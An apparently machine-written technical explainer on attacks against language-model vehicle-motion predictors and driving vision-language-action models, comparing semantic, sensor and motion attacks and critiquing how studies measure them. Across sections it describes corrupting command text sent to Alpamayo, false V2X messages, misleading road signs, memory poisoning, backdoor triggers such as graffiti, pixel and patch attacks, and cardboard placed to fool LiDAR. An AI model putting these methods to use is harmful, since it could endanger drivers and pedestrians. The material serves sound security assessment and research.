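# Semantic attacks on language models that predict vehicle motion, and how they differ from sensor attacks

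## How a language model predicts where vehicles will go

Trajectory prediction means forecasting the path that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will follow over the next few seconds. An automated car needs these forecasts because it has to act before other road users finish what they are doing. In a conventional driving system, perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and LiDAR (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A predictor takes that list, usually with a map, and outputs likely future paths. A planner then chooses a path for the car itself, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it.

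Most predictors are neural networks that work directly on numbers. More recently, researchers have also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for prediction. They hope that a model with broad knowledge of traffic will handle interactions between vehicles better and can explain its forecasts in words. But false text can mislead a model that takes text as input, and how far it does so depends on the language model's role. The language model can be the whole predictor, supply hints to a conventional one, or form part of a larger model that takes in camera images and produces a finished path. Here, "language-model predictor" covers all three.

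### Prediction as text

In *LC-LLM*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) turned the entire prediction task into text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, to predict lane changes. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrow set of examples, in this case 144,000 from highD, a collection of vehicle tracks recorded on German highways.

Each prompt consists of a fixed system message and a scene description. The system message defines the task, the coordinate system and the answer format. The scene description gives the number of lanes, the lane, speed and type of the vehicle whose motion is being predicted, its track over the past two seconds, and the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions. The model outputs a manoeuvre (0 for keeping the lane, 1 for a change to the left, 2 for a change to the right) and the vehicle's position at each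 of the next four seconds.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, rebuilt this predictor with Peng's data and code, and their appendix contains a complete example. In it, a car is in the rightmost lane of a four-lane highway, moving forwards at 78.52 km/h and drifting left at 2.05 km/h. Wang and Liu call this car, whose path the model predicts, the "ego vehicle", though that term usually means the car that carries the software. Peng and colleagues call the predicted car the target vehicle. An automated car using this method would need a separate prompt for each neighbour it forecasts, with that neighbour at the origin.

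Software fills in a template with the measurements. Six positions, recorded 0.4 seconds apart, trace the car's path from 41.30 m back to its current position at (0, 0). The two neighbouring vehicles are a car at the left front, 103 m away and travelling at 85.43 km/h, and a car at the left rear, 60 m away and travelling at 91.84 km/h. The model receives no image, so its input doesn't show whether the car's indicator is flashing.

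A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so 78.52 becomes 7, 8, a point, 5 and 2. From these tokens the network computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one to the text and repeats. The predicted path therefore comes out digit by digit. During training, Peng and colleagues minimised the usual language-modelling loss:

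L = −Σ log P(correct token i | earlier answer tokens, scene description)

The sum includes only the tokens of the answer and does not measure error in metres. A wrong digit in the tens place can therefore add as much to the sum as a wrong digit in the hundredths place, although the first puts the car at least ten metres off and the second only a few centimetres.

In the example, the model predicts a left lane change and the four positions below. The constant-speed columns come from simple arithmetic on the two speeds in the prompt.

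| Time | Predicted distance forwards | At constant speed | Predicted distance left | At constant drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 22.07 m | 21.81 m | 0.59 m | 0.57 m |
| 2 s | 44.45 m | 43.62 m | 1.08 m | 1.14 m |
| 3 s | 66.97 m | 65.43 m | 1.42 m | 1.71 m |
| 4 s | 89.56 m | 87.24 m | 1.61 m | 2.28 m |

The predicted forward positions stay close to constant speed, even though the prompt gives an acceleration of 2.20 m/s², which would carry the car about 105 m in four seconds if it lasted. The model presumably learned from its training data that drivers soon ease off. The path ends 1.61 m to the left, less than half the width of a typical highway lane, so it covers only part of the manoeuvre in the label.

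One line of the prompt gives a sideways acceleration of −2.20 m/s², which is strongly to the right, but the six past positions show a slowly growing drift to the left. This is probably just an error in the appendix. Still, the design has no step that compares one line of the text with another.

Peng and colleagues also trained their model to write chain-of-thought, which is reasoning written before or alongside the answer. Wang and Liu left this out of their baseline and added it in a variant. For the same car, the variant lists the sideways speed, the acceleration and the free space at the left front, then gives the likely behaviour, which is changing left to the fast lane. The training examples for this reasoning came from rules. Peng's rules flag a sideways speed above 1.5 km/h or an acceleration above 0.4 m/s², and they count the left front as "free" if the vehicle there is faster than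 the target. The model has therefore learned to reproduce a checklist, which may or may not influence the path it predicts.

On 24,000 test samples, LC-LLM reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.1% for predicting the manoeuvre, compared with 87.7% for a conventional Transformer network. The gap was widest three to four seconds before the lane change, when LC-LLM scored 93.0% and the Transformer scored 79.0%. Almost all of LC-LLM's accuracy came from fine-tuning. The original Llama model scored 21%, and its typical error in forward position after four seconds was about 63 m, compared with 0.66 m for LC-LLM.

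These scores somewhat overstate the model's practical value. Two thirds of the test samples were lane changes, while highD as a whole has 5,600 complete lane changes among 110,000 vehicles, so false alarms would matter more in ordinary traffic. Peng and colleagues tested only on highways. The model also took 26.72 seconds to process a batch of 32 scenes, roughly 2,000 times as long as the conventional networks.

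### Hints for a conventional predictor

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Powered Context-aware Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to describe traffic scenes and a conventional network, the Motion Transformer, to forecast motion. They gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, a drawing of each scene from above and text about speeds, distances and the type of lane. GPT-4V returned words from fixed lists for the road user's probable intention (such as going straight), what the situation allows (such as slowing down) and the kind of place (such as an intersection). Code converted these words into a short vector of numbers, which the Motion Transformer combined with its own encoding of the scene to predict paths for the next eight seconds.

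The benefit was small. Mean average precision, the main score on this benchmark, rose from 0.3432 to 0.3527, and the average error of the best predicted path stayed at 0.67 m. On its own, GPT-4V included the right intention in its list of guesses 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the Motion Transformer. GPT-4V also cost about $0.10 per road user, which would have come to nearly $200,000 for the full dataset, so Zheng and colleagues had it label only 0.7% of the data and copied each label to the most similar scenes. A wrong label therefore spreads to every scene it is copied to.

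An attacker can manipulate less here than in LC-LLM. The conventional network still receives the measured motion, and the language model adds only a few words from a fixed list. This should limit the damage from a false hint, but Zheng and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### From camera images to a path

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) replaces most of the chain. It takes camera images and text and outputs a planned trajectory, often with written reasoning. The chip maker NVIDIA described one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its inputs are images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction or a passenger's command. An encoder turns each image into tokens (160 for a 448-by-280-pixel image). These join the motion and text tokens in a single sequence, which goes to Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained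 on physical scenes.

Cosmos-Reason generates its reasoning before the trajectory. Each part of the output depends on everything before it, so the reasoning can in principle shape the path. LC-LLM writes positions as digits, but Cosmos-Reason produces special trajectory tokens, which a second network, the "action expert", turns into a smooth path of 64 points at ten per second. NVIDIA found raw positions too sensitive to sensor noise, so the model predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. Standard equations of motion convert these into position, heading and speed. This keeps the path physically drivable but does not guarantee that it is safe.

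NVIDIA taught the model to reason with a dataset in which every explanation names a driving decision from a closed list, such as yielding or changing lane, and cites only causes already visible at that moment. Reinforcement learning then rewarded explanations that agreed with the path. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version without reasoning, and 35% less driving off the road in simulation. In road tests the model needed 99 milliseconds per cycle. Outside researchers study slightly different versions. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), which attacked Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 through the text input, reports that the first had only supervised training and that the second added reinforcement learning.

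In Alpamayo, "ego vehicle" has its usual meaning, and the output is the car's own plan. Researchers also call this prediction, but a wrong path from a driving VLA is already the plan, while a wrong forecast of another car still has to pass through a planner, which may have other information.

### What was on the road by late 2026

Speed is the main obstacle to putting such models in cars. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) puts the time available for one control cycle at 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one pass through a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. To save time, some developers use language only in training and ship a model without it. DualDriveVLA, a research system, calls its language model in about 15% of scenes. Other developers run a smaller language model on every frame. Systems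 labeled "VLA" therefore differ widely in how much language they process while driving.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has put a model of this type in customers' cars. In September 2026 it began sending its Mach VLA 2.0 to cars from the 2022 to 2025 model years, an update for nearly a million users, according to 智见Time (2026), in *近百万辆老车背后，理想的跨平台技术答卷*. The company calls it a vision-language-action model and puts its response time at 0.28 seconds, according to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026). The November release notes in IT之家's *理想汽车 OTA 8.7.0 开启推送* describe a "VLA driver large model" that carries out compound spoken commands, such as driving to the garage and then pulling over by a particular lift lobby. If a passenger asks for "the lane next to us", the system asks which side. Cars from the 2026 model year received similar functions a few days earlier, according to IT之家's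 *理想汽车 OTA 9.2.0 开启推送*. Li Auto lists all of these functions as driver assistance. Spoken commands clearly reach the driving software, but the release notes do not specify whether the model also writes out reasoning as it drives.

Alpamayo has been slower to reach customers' cars. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would reach US buyers with Alpamayo's reasoning in the first quarter, Electrek reported. By November, Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* page listed the first half of 2027 for the United States and Germany. An early-access programme was due to start in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Mercedes already sells a system called MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO in China, but developed that one with Momenta instead of NVIDIA.

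It is also uncertain how much of Alpamayo the Mercedes will contain. NVIDIA describes the capabilities in its production software as "refined, optimized and engineered for production", which could mean the car runs a reasoning model or just a driving model that benefited from one. In October 2026 NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters designed to run ten times a second on car hardware. Volvo cars and Bolt robotaxis with Alpamayo software were still only planned.

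LC-LLM and the GPT-4V hybrid are research systems that their developers tested on recorded traffic. Alpamayo-R1 has driven on real roads in NVIDIA's own trials. It gets a lot of attention from security researchers, partly because it is available. Teymoorianfard and colleagues knew of no other industry driving VLA that outsiders could test as fully.

### Semantic, sensor and motion attacks

A semantic attack exploits the meaning of what the model reads or reasons about. Suppose a car receives a false report that the right lane is closed ahead, sent over V2X (radio communication between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment). The model predicts that traffic in that lane will merge left, even though every camera and radar is working correctly. Yang, Gao and Rao (2026), in *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, regard this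 as a new kind of weakness because the attacker never touches the raw sensor signals and the resulting error may not produce the numerical anomalies that conventional detectors look for. Their article is a commentary and reports no experiments.

A sensor attack corrupts the signal from a camera, LiDAR or radar, or causes errors in how the perception software processes that signal. For example, an attacker might fire laser pulses at a LiDAR unit to make it register a car on an empty road.

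In a motion attack, a real vehicle follows a path chosen to make other cars mispredict its motion. A driver might edge towards the lane line and back, causing the automated car behind to brake for a lane change that never happens. The sensors have measured the movement correctly, and a scene description based on their measurements would be true.

Semantic and sensor attacks differ in where the false information enters. A misleading roadside sign is a semantic attack because the camera records the sign accurately and the error lies in what the sign means. In the highway example, an attacker could falsify the speed of 85.43 km/h by sending a false radio message, which would be a semantic attack, or by tampering with the radar that measured it, which would be a sensor attack. The model would receive exactly the same digits in both cases. Wang and Liu, who altered single values in prompts like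 the one in that example, consider both routes possible.

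## Deciding what the attacker can alter and what counts as success

A false speed can reach a language-model predictor by radio or through a tampered radar, and these routes require quite different kinds of attacker. An assessment therefore starts by listing every place where somebody could change what the model receives or has learned. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts attacks by the part of the system that fails, from perception through planning to stored memory. Sorting them by who can alter each input is more useful to a carmaker deciding what to protect.

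### Routes into the model

| Route | Who can write to it | Access needed | Vehicles exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals | Anyone near the car with the right equipment | A clear line to the sensor, commonly within about 100 m for LiDAR | Usually one |
| V2X messages | Any vehicle or roadside unit with valid credentials | Control of a radio unit, or false readings fed to an honest one | Every receiver in radio range |
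| Text visible on the road | Anyone who can put up a sign or paint a surface | A spot that passing cameras can see | Every passing car with a vulnerable model |
| Passenger and navigation commands | Passengers, navigation providers, and intruders in the software between them and the model | A seat in the car, a user account or a software break-in | One, or many through a shared navigation service |
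| Retrieved examples | Anyone who can add to the car's memory or database | Write access to some entries, or a way to get chosen experiences stored | One if the memory is local, a fleet if it is shared |
| Training data | Data suppliers, labellers and publishers of public datasets | Write access before training and, for a backdoor, a trigger later | Every car that runs the model |

Altering sensor signals is difficult because of the equipment and geometry involved. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a LiDAR attack that needs only a line of sight to the victim and at least one object in the scene. The physical test used a spoofing device behind the target vehicle but did not fully demonstrate the attack while both were moving. The 100 m figure in the table comes from *SoK* (2022), a review of spoofing attacks on robotic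 vehicles.

Cryptographic protection for V2X messages mainly guards against outsiders. In North America, each enrolled vehicle signs its messages with short-lived certificates, and receivers check the signature before acting. The signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show that its contents are true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains that a compromised car with valid credentials can broadcast a false speed that passes every check, and so can an otherwise uncompromised car with a tampered sensor. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) lists taking over a vehicle's on-board radio unit as one way to insert false messages.

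The assessor's assumptions about attacks on messages limit what the test can find. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) assumes that messages are authentic and covers only attacks through prompts. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested simulated cars that send each other descriptions in ordinary language over radios with a range of 200 m. They distinguish four levels of access, in which an attacker can block messages, delay or replay them, change their content, or invent extra vehicles that back up a false report.

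An attacker needs no credentials or electronics to put up a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading signs into the visual input of drone and driving models and also tested a real robotic vehicle.

Commands are harder to alter from outside the car. Teymoorianfard and colleagues assume an attacker who alters the digital text on its way to Alpamayo, not the sound in the cabin. This is a strong assumption, because the attacker presumably already has access to the car's software. But background noise or an unfamiliar accent can also garble a command, so their test also measures ordinary reliability.

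Some driving agents look up stored examples of similar situations before they choose an action. *AgentPoison* (2024) planted malicious examples in such a store. According to *MemPoison* (2026), earlier attacks of this kind rest on simplifying assumptions and fail against agents that select what to remember. An assessor should therefore check whether a planted example survives that selection, not just whether an attacker could submit it.

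Altering training data gives the attacker the widest reach, but a backdoor requires access twice, first to plant it and then to present the trigger. The difficulty of the second step varies a lot. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) compares a trigger word, which the attacker must break into the running system to insert, with an ordinary object left at the roadside. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti as a trigger, which combines altered training data with text visible on the road.

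### Attacker knowledge and budgets

The next assumption is how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Testers use this worst case to find out how badly the system could fail. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

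A black-box attacker can still test attacks before using them on the target vehicle. Wang and Liu suggest that the attacker could query the model in another vehicle that runs the same software, or train an imitation of it. Alpamayo is publicly available, so an attacker could study it in full and then try the resulting attacks on a car with related software. NIST notes that some attacks developed on open language models also work on closed ones.

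Wang and Liu's black-box attacker relies on hindsight. Their search scores each altered prompt by the distance between the resulting prediction and the vehicle's true future path, which is available in a recording but not during live driving. A real attacker could instead measure the distance from the model's prediction for the unaltered prompt, but might then choose different changes.

A perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change. Wang and Liu allow a change to one number describing one neighbouring vehicle, by at most 10%:

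0.9x ≤ x′ ≤ 1.1x

Here x is the true value and x′ the altered one. In Wang and Liu's example prompt, the car at the left rear is travelling at 91.84 km/h and is 60 m away, so the attacker could write any speed from 82.66 to 101.02 km/h or any distance from 54 to 66 m. Wang and Liu compare changes within this limit to subtle sensor noise or minor tampering, but an error of 9 km/h would be large for a radar, which measures speed directly. A percentage limit is also uneven, because it permits a 10 m error for a car 100 m away and only 1 m for a car 10 m away.

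Text needs a different budget. Teymoorianfard and colleagues permit changed capitals, scrambled words and stray characters, but the command must keep its intended meaning. Neither a limit on the size of the change nor a requirement to preserve meaning suits a false message, since swapping "open" for "closed" changes only a few letters but reverses the meaning. A better budget would restrict what the attacker may assert, for example one false statement about one vehicle that the car's cameras cannot see. It should also cap the number of attempts, forged identities and planted examples.

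### Measuring errors in the prediction

Two common measures express the error in metres. Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and the true position at time t, over T points in time. Then

ADE = (1/T) Σ eₜ

RMSE = √[(1/T) Σ eₜ²]

ADE is the average displacement error, and RMSE is the root mean square error. If a prediction is off by 1 m at each of four seconds, both equal 1 m. If it is exact for the first three seconds and off by 4 m at the fourth, ADE is still 1 m but RMSE is 2 m, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

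Papers also average over different things. Wang and Liu calculate RMSE across test scenes for each second and each direction, then average the two directions. Without an attack, their model's error at four seconds is 0.62 m sideways and 0.78 m forwards. They report the mean, 0.70 m, but the combined straight-line error is about 1.0 m. Reporting the two directions separately is better, because an extra metre sideways can put a car across a lane line, while an extra metre forwards seldom matters at highway speed.

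Many models output several candidate paths. Researchers often score these with min-ADE, the ADE of the best candidate. This score can hide a dangerous path if the model also produced a good one.

Manoeuvre predictions need a different measure, usually F1. Suppose that 100 vehicles really change to the left lane, and that the model predicts 90 left changes, of which 81 are correct. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, 81/90 or 90%. Recall is the share of real lane changes that the model found, 81/100 or 81%. F1 combines them:

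F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 85%

When a model predicts three manoeuvres, researchers commonly calculate F1 for each and take the mean. F1 gives false alarms and missed lane changes equal weight, even though a false alarm usually leads to needless braking and a missed lane change can lead to a crash.

Percentages can also make these changes look larger or smaller than they are. Wang and Liu's attack raised the mean position error by 29%, or 20 cm.

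### Measuring harm

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack met its success criterion, so it depends on the criterion as well as the attack. Teymoorianfard and colleagues count a success in their closed-loop test when corrupted text pushes the car more than 0.5 m further off its reference path than in a clean run, for at least four consecutive steps. By this definition, the attack on Alpamayo 1 succeeded in 72% of clips. The rate fell to 58% with a threshold of 1 m and 32% with a threshold of 3 m. Changing the required duration made less difference. The rate was 76% when a single step was enough and 68% when the deviation had to last for eleven steps.

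A deviation of half a metre may be harmless or fatal, depending on what is beside the car. Sensor attacks can also succeed technically without causing an accident. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks disrupt automated vehicles, an attack that hides an object from LiDAR leads to a collision only if the car relies mainly on LiDAR when combining its sensor data, the attack is nearly continuous, and the hidden object is moving and close by.

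Collision rate measures harm more directly, but studies use different denominators. Teymoorianfard and colleagues report a percentage of cases, while Gao and colleagues count collisions per kilometre. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, false message content hardly changed the rate of collisions with other vehicles (0.51 per kilometre before, 0.55 after), but it cut the average share of the route completed from 72% to 43%. A car can fail seriously and still have a low collision rate, because a car that stays stopped will rarely hit anything.

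Their driving score covers both problems. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48%.

The measured harm also depends on which cases are averaged. In their open-loop tests, Teymoorianfard and colleagues report safety measures only for successful attacks. Corrupted text made Alpamayo 1 produce a wrong path in 34% of scenes, and the collision rate in those scenes rose by 5.8 percentage points. If the rate didn't change in the other scenes, the rise across all scenes was about 2 points.

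Time to collision (TTC) captures near misses. It is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed and course:

TTC = gap / closing speed

In Wang and Liu's example, the predicted car travels at 78.52 km/h and the car at the left rear at 91.84 km/h. If the predicted car moved left now, the 60 m gap would close at 3.70 m/s, giving a TTC of about 16 seconds. If an attacker lowered the second car's reported speed by the permitted 10%, the apparent TTC would rise to 52 seconds, although nothing on the road had changed. TTC can also miss danger, because it is infinite for a car driving 5 m behind another at exactly the same speed. This gives Teymoorianfard and colleagues good reason to report near encounters as well.

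All of these numbers depend on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model sees a recorded scene and outputs a path, and the recording continues whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the predicted path and generates the next view from its new position, so a small error can grow or the model can correct it. Closed-loop tests are more realistic, but they still simplify driving. Gao and colleagues' simulator waits for every model to answer before it advances, so it doesn't penalize slow answers, even though a real car would keep moving in the meantime.

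Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Their path attack on Alpamayo 1 succeeded in 34% of 195 open-loop scenes and 72% of 50 closed-loop clips, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The open-loop attacker had up to 100 attempts at each scene and had to raise min-ADE by 1 m. The closed-loop test used one random corruption at each step and a threshold of 0.5 m in the car's actual position.

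### Many attempts and few scenes

The number of attempts can transform a result. If one random corruption succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 5%, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. With 100 attempts, the chance exceeds 99%. A paper could truthfully report either 5% or 92% for the same model and corruption.

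Some real scenes are easier to attack than others. In open-loop tests of Alpamayo 1, Teymoorianfard and colleagues report a 34% success rate after 100 attempts, with successful searches taking 19 attempts on average. If all scenes were equally vulnerable, that success rate would imply that a single attempt works about 0.4% of the time, and successful searches would take 47 attempts on average. Evidently, the attack succeeds quickly in some scenes, while in most it fails on all 100 attempts. A useful report would include the success rate for a single attempt and show how it varies between scenes.

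The best-of-N figure describes a real danger only if the attacker can test attacks in advance. Someone with a copy of the model and photographs of a junction could test 50 signs and put up the most effective one, but someone trying to corrupt a message about passing traffic gets perhaps one attempt before the scene changes.

Small samples add uncertainty of their own. For a success rate p measured on n independent cases, the approximate 95% margin is

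1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

A rate of 72% on 50 clips has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 48% in the same test, with a margin of about 14 points. The newer model is probably more robust, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

Rare events are even harder to measure. A model with no collisions in 50 clips could still have a true collision rate of nearly 6%. Wang and Liu's 1,000 test scenes give much tighter estimates, with a margin of roughly 2 points on a score of 92%. These margins don't account for the possibility that the chosen scenes differ from ordinary traffic.

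### Three controls

The first control is a random change of the same size. If random and chosen changes do equal damage, the model is just sensitive to noise. In Wang and Liu's test, random changes left the mean error after four seconds at 0.66 m, slightly below the 0.70 m without any change, while the optimised attack raised it to 0.90 m. The damage therefore depends on which number is changed and to what value.

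The comparison still favours the attack because the search gets more attempts. It keeps five candidate changes and improves them over up to ten rounds, or about 50 attempts per scene, while the random control apparently had one. A fairer control would try 50 random changes and keep the most damaging. This would separate the benefit of the search method from the benefit of making more attempts.

For attacks that add text, the control should add harmless text of the same length. When Gao and colleagues replaced the messages from other cars with meaningless characters, the driving score rose from 34.7% with no characters to 40.0% with 4,096. They think the longer input lets the model do more computation, though on 32 scenarios the gain could also be due to chance. Without this control, a test might attribute an effect of the message's length to its content.

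The second control is to subtract the error that the model makes anyway:

excess error = error under attack − error in the clean run

Suppose a model's path is 0.9 m from the reference path without an attack and 1.6 m from it with one. The excess error is 0.7 m, which would not count as a success under a 1 m threshold, although the raw error of 1.6 m would. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the clean error in this way in both of their tests. The subtraction can miss real changes. If the clean path lies 1 m to the left of the reference and the attacked path 1 m to the right, the excess is zero, even though the attack moved the path by 2 m. An assessor should therefore also report the distance between the clean and attacked paths.

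The third control is to repeat the clean run. Many language models generate text partly at random, and a simulator can add further variation, so two runs with identical inputs may end differently. Wang and Liu fixed the random seed, which makes a result repeatable but does not show how much it would change with another seed. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the error of one clean run per clip and argue that this keeps ordinary variation from counting as success. This is only partly right, because subtraction removes the drift that both runs share but leaves each run's own random drift in the difference.

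The remedy is to compare clean runs with each other, using the same threshold and four-step rule. If 20% of clean pairs met the criterion, for example, the corrupted text would account for only 52 of the 72 percentage points. Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not report the rate for clean pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 72% comes from the attack.

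## Attacks on sensors and on observed motion

A language-model predictor inherits the weaknesses of the sensors that feed it. Researchers have studied those weaknesses for longer than they have studied false text, and have tested some of them with real cars. Their results provide a baseline for judging semantic attacks.

### Pixels, patches and LiDAR points

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, one per colour, usually from 0 to 255. In a pixel attack, the attacker adds a small amount δ to each number and keeps every change within a limit ε:

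altered value = original value + δ, where |δ| ≤ ε

A common limit on the change to each pixel is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. A white-box attacker usually finds the perturbation δ by projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Each change is tiny, but an image contains many of them, and they all push the output the same way. To use the result on a car, the attacker must alter the image between the camera and the driving software.

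An attacker can use a printed patch without breaking into the vehicle's systems. The patch can contain any printable colours but is confined to one area, such as a poster. It also has to work from different distances and in different light, so attackers optimise its average effect over many random shifts and changes of brightness. The patches in this section are meaningless patterns, unlike posters with readable text or altered scenery that looks natural.

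Patterns can also distort distance estimates. A stereo camera estimates depth by finding the same point in two images. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida reported striped patterns that cause errors in this calculation.

LiDAR measures distance from the time t that a laser pulse takes to return:

distance = speed of light × t / 2

A LiDAR pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has reflected off an object 30 m away. An attacker can detect the pulse and send back a fake one, and every extra 10 nanoseconds of delay makes the false point appear 1.5 m farther away. This requires precise timing, so placing ordinary objects next to a real car is easier. The LiDAR measures these objects correctly, but the extra points cause the detection software to estimate the car's position and heading incorrectly.

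### How cardboard makes a parked car appear to move

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, used cardboard to make driving software predict that a parked car was about to pull out. The error passes through the software in five steps:

1. The LiDAR records points from the parked car and from the cardboard around it.
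2. The detector fits a box to these points. The cardboard typically shifts the box by up to 1 m and can turn its heading round to face backwards.
3. The tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a history, so a shift in the box looks like movement. If the box jumps 1 m between frames half a second apart, the parked car appears to travel at 2 m/s.
4. The predictor extends this movement into the future. At 2 m/s, the car would travel 6 m in three seconds, far enough to enter the next lane.
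5. The planner finds that the predicted path crosses its own and brakes, accelerates or changes lane.

The attacker controls only the first step and has to work backwards from the fourth. Lou and colleagues began by testing which past position most affects the predicted path. Their main predictor was Trajectron++, a conventional neural network that received five past positions. Without an attack, the parked car's predicted path stayed 6.3 m on average from the approaching car's planned path. Altering the oldest position reduced this to 6.1 m, while altering the newest reduced it to 2.7 m. A second predictor, AgentFormer, showed the same pattern less strongly.

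The attack targets the moment when the approaching car reaches a chosen point on the road. The attacker first finds a false position and heading that would make the two paths meet at a range of speeds, then searches for cardboard positions that produce roughly this error in the detector.

On 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, the attack made the two paths cross in up to 63% of cases, using up to 2,000 queries to the driving software. Lou and colleagues call this the collision rate, but no cars crashed, even in simulation. With 100 queries the rate was 40%, and more than half of the car's new plans contained what they class as a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. They count a plan as a sudden brake if it falls more than 2 m behind the original, so some of these brakes would be fairly mild.

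The physical test used a parked Tesla, two A3-sized sheets of cardboard and a test car with a LiDAR unit on top. The attack shifted the planned path by more than 1 m in 18 of 20 runs, at about 5 and 10 km/h. Randomly placed cardboard never did so in ten runs, which shows that the positions matter. The test car only recorded data as it drove past, and Lou and colleagues fed the recordings to the driving software afterwards. The test therefore shows that real cardboard can change a plan, but not how a moving car would have responded.

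The attacker in this test knew the whole driving system and had recorded the site in advance. The attack also depended on how accurately the sheets were placed. It worked in three of five runs when the researchers moved each sheet by 10 cm, and in one when they moved each by 30 cm. The effect fades once the car has passed the chosen point.

*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to make the effect last. The method calculates a harmful false position for each of five successive frames, then searches for a cardboard layout that comes close to producing all five. The search compares ten candidate layouts at a time and moves them towards the best ones found so far. The method also treats each piece of cardboard as a single point, so the result depends less on the cardboard's exact size and angle.

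On 50 nuScenes scenes, this made the predicted and planned paths cross in 64% of cases at the chosen frame, compared with 42% for Lou's method. Averaged over that frame and the three before it, the rates were 53% and 26%. The improvement over several frames is fairly convincing, but the exact figures are not. With 50 scenes, the margin of error on 64% is about 13 points, and the rate varied erratically as Yu and colleagues changed the number of candidate layouts. It was 50% with five, 64% with ten, 44% with fifteen and 68% with twenty.

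The two papers also report different results on how precisely the victim has to drive for the attack to work. In Yu's test, Lou's attack stopped working if the car was 10 cm from the chosen point. In Lou's own road test, it still worked in five of ten runs after the researchers moved the car's path 1 m sideways. The two tests used different measures of success, which may explain part of the gap.

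The attacks in both papers targeted conventional predictors. LC-LLM, the text-based lane-change predictor, also receives a short history of positions, so a false track would appear in its prompt as ordinary numbers. LC-LLM might respond differently from the conventional predictors, but nothing in its prompt would show that the car was parked.

### Driving a misleading path

Motion attacks need no cardboard, because the attacker's own driving misleads the predictor.

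Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved each past position in recorded paths by up to 1 m, while keeping speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration within the range found in the data. Across ten combinations of predictor and dataset, the attack raised the average displacement error by 167% and the error at the final position by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the prediction moved by more than half a lane width. This count appears to include forward and backward movement, where half a lane width matters much less than it does sideways.

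Those figures come from attacks on a single prediction. A driving system makes new predictions several times a second, so one bad prediction may have little effect. When Zhang and colleagues tried to mislead every prediction for three seconds on one urban dataset, the share of deviations above half a lane width fell from 54% to 22%.

Even so, a sustained attack could cause hard braking. In one example, a car driving alongside the victim stayed within 0.5 m of its original path, but the model predicted that it would cut in. The planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, then required braking at 12 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve on a dry road. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack on Apollo in a simulator.

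Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, questioned whether a real car could follow such paths. The nuScenes data used here has two positions per second. At that rate, moving one position by 1 m changes the implied acceleration by

2 × 1 m / (0.5 s)² = 8 m/s²

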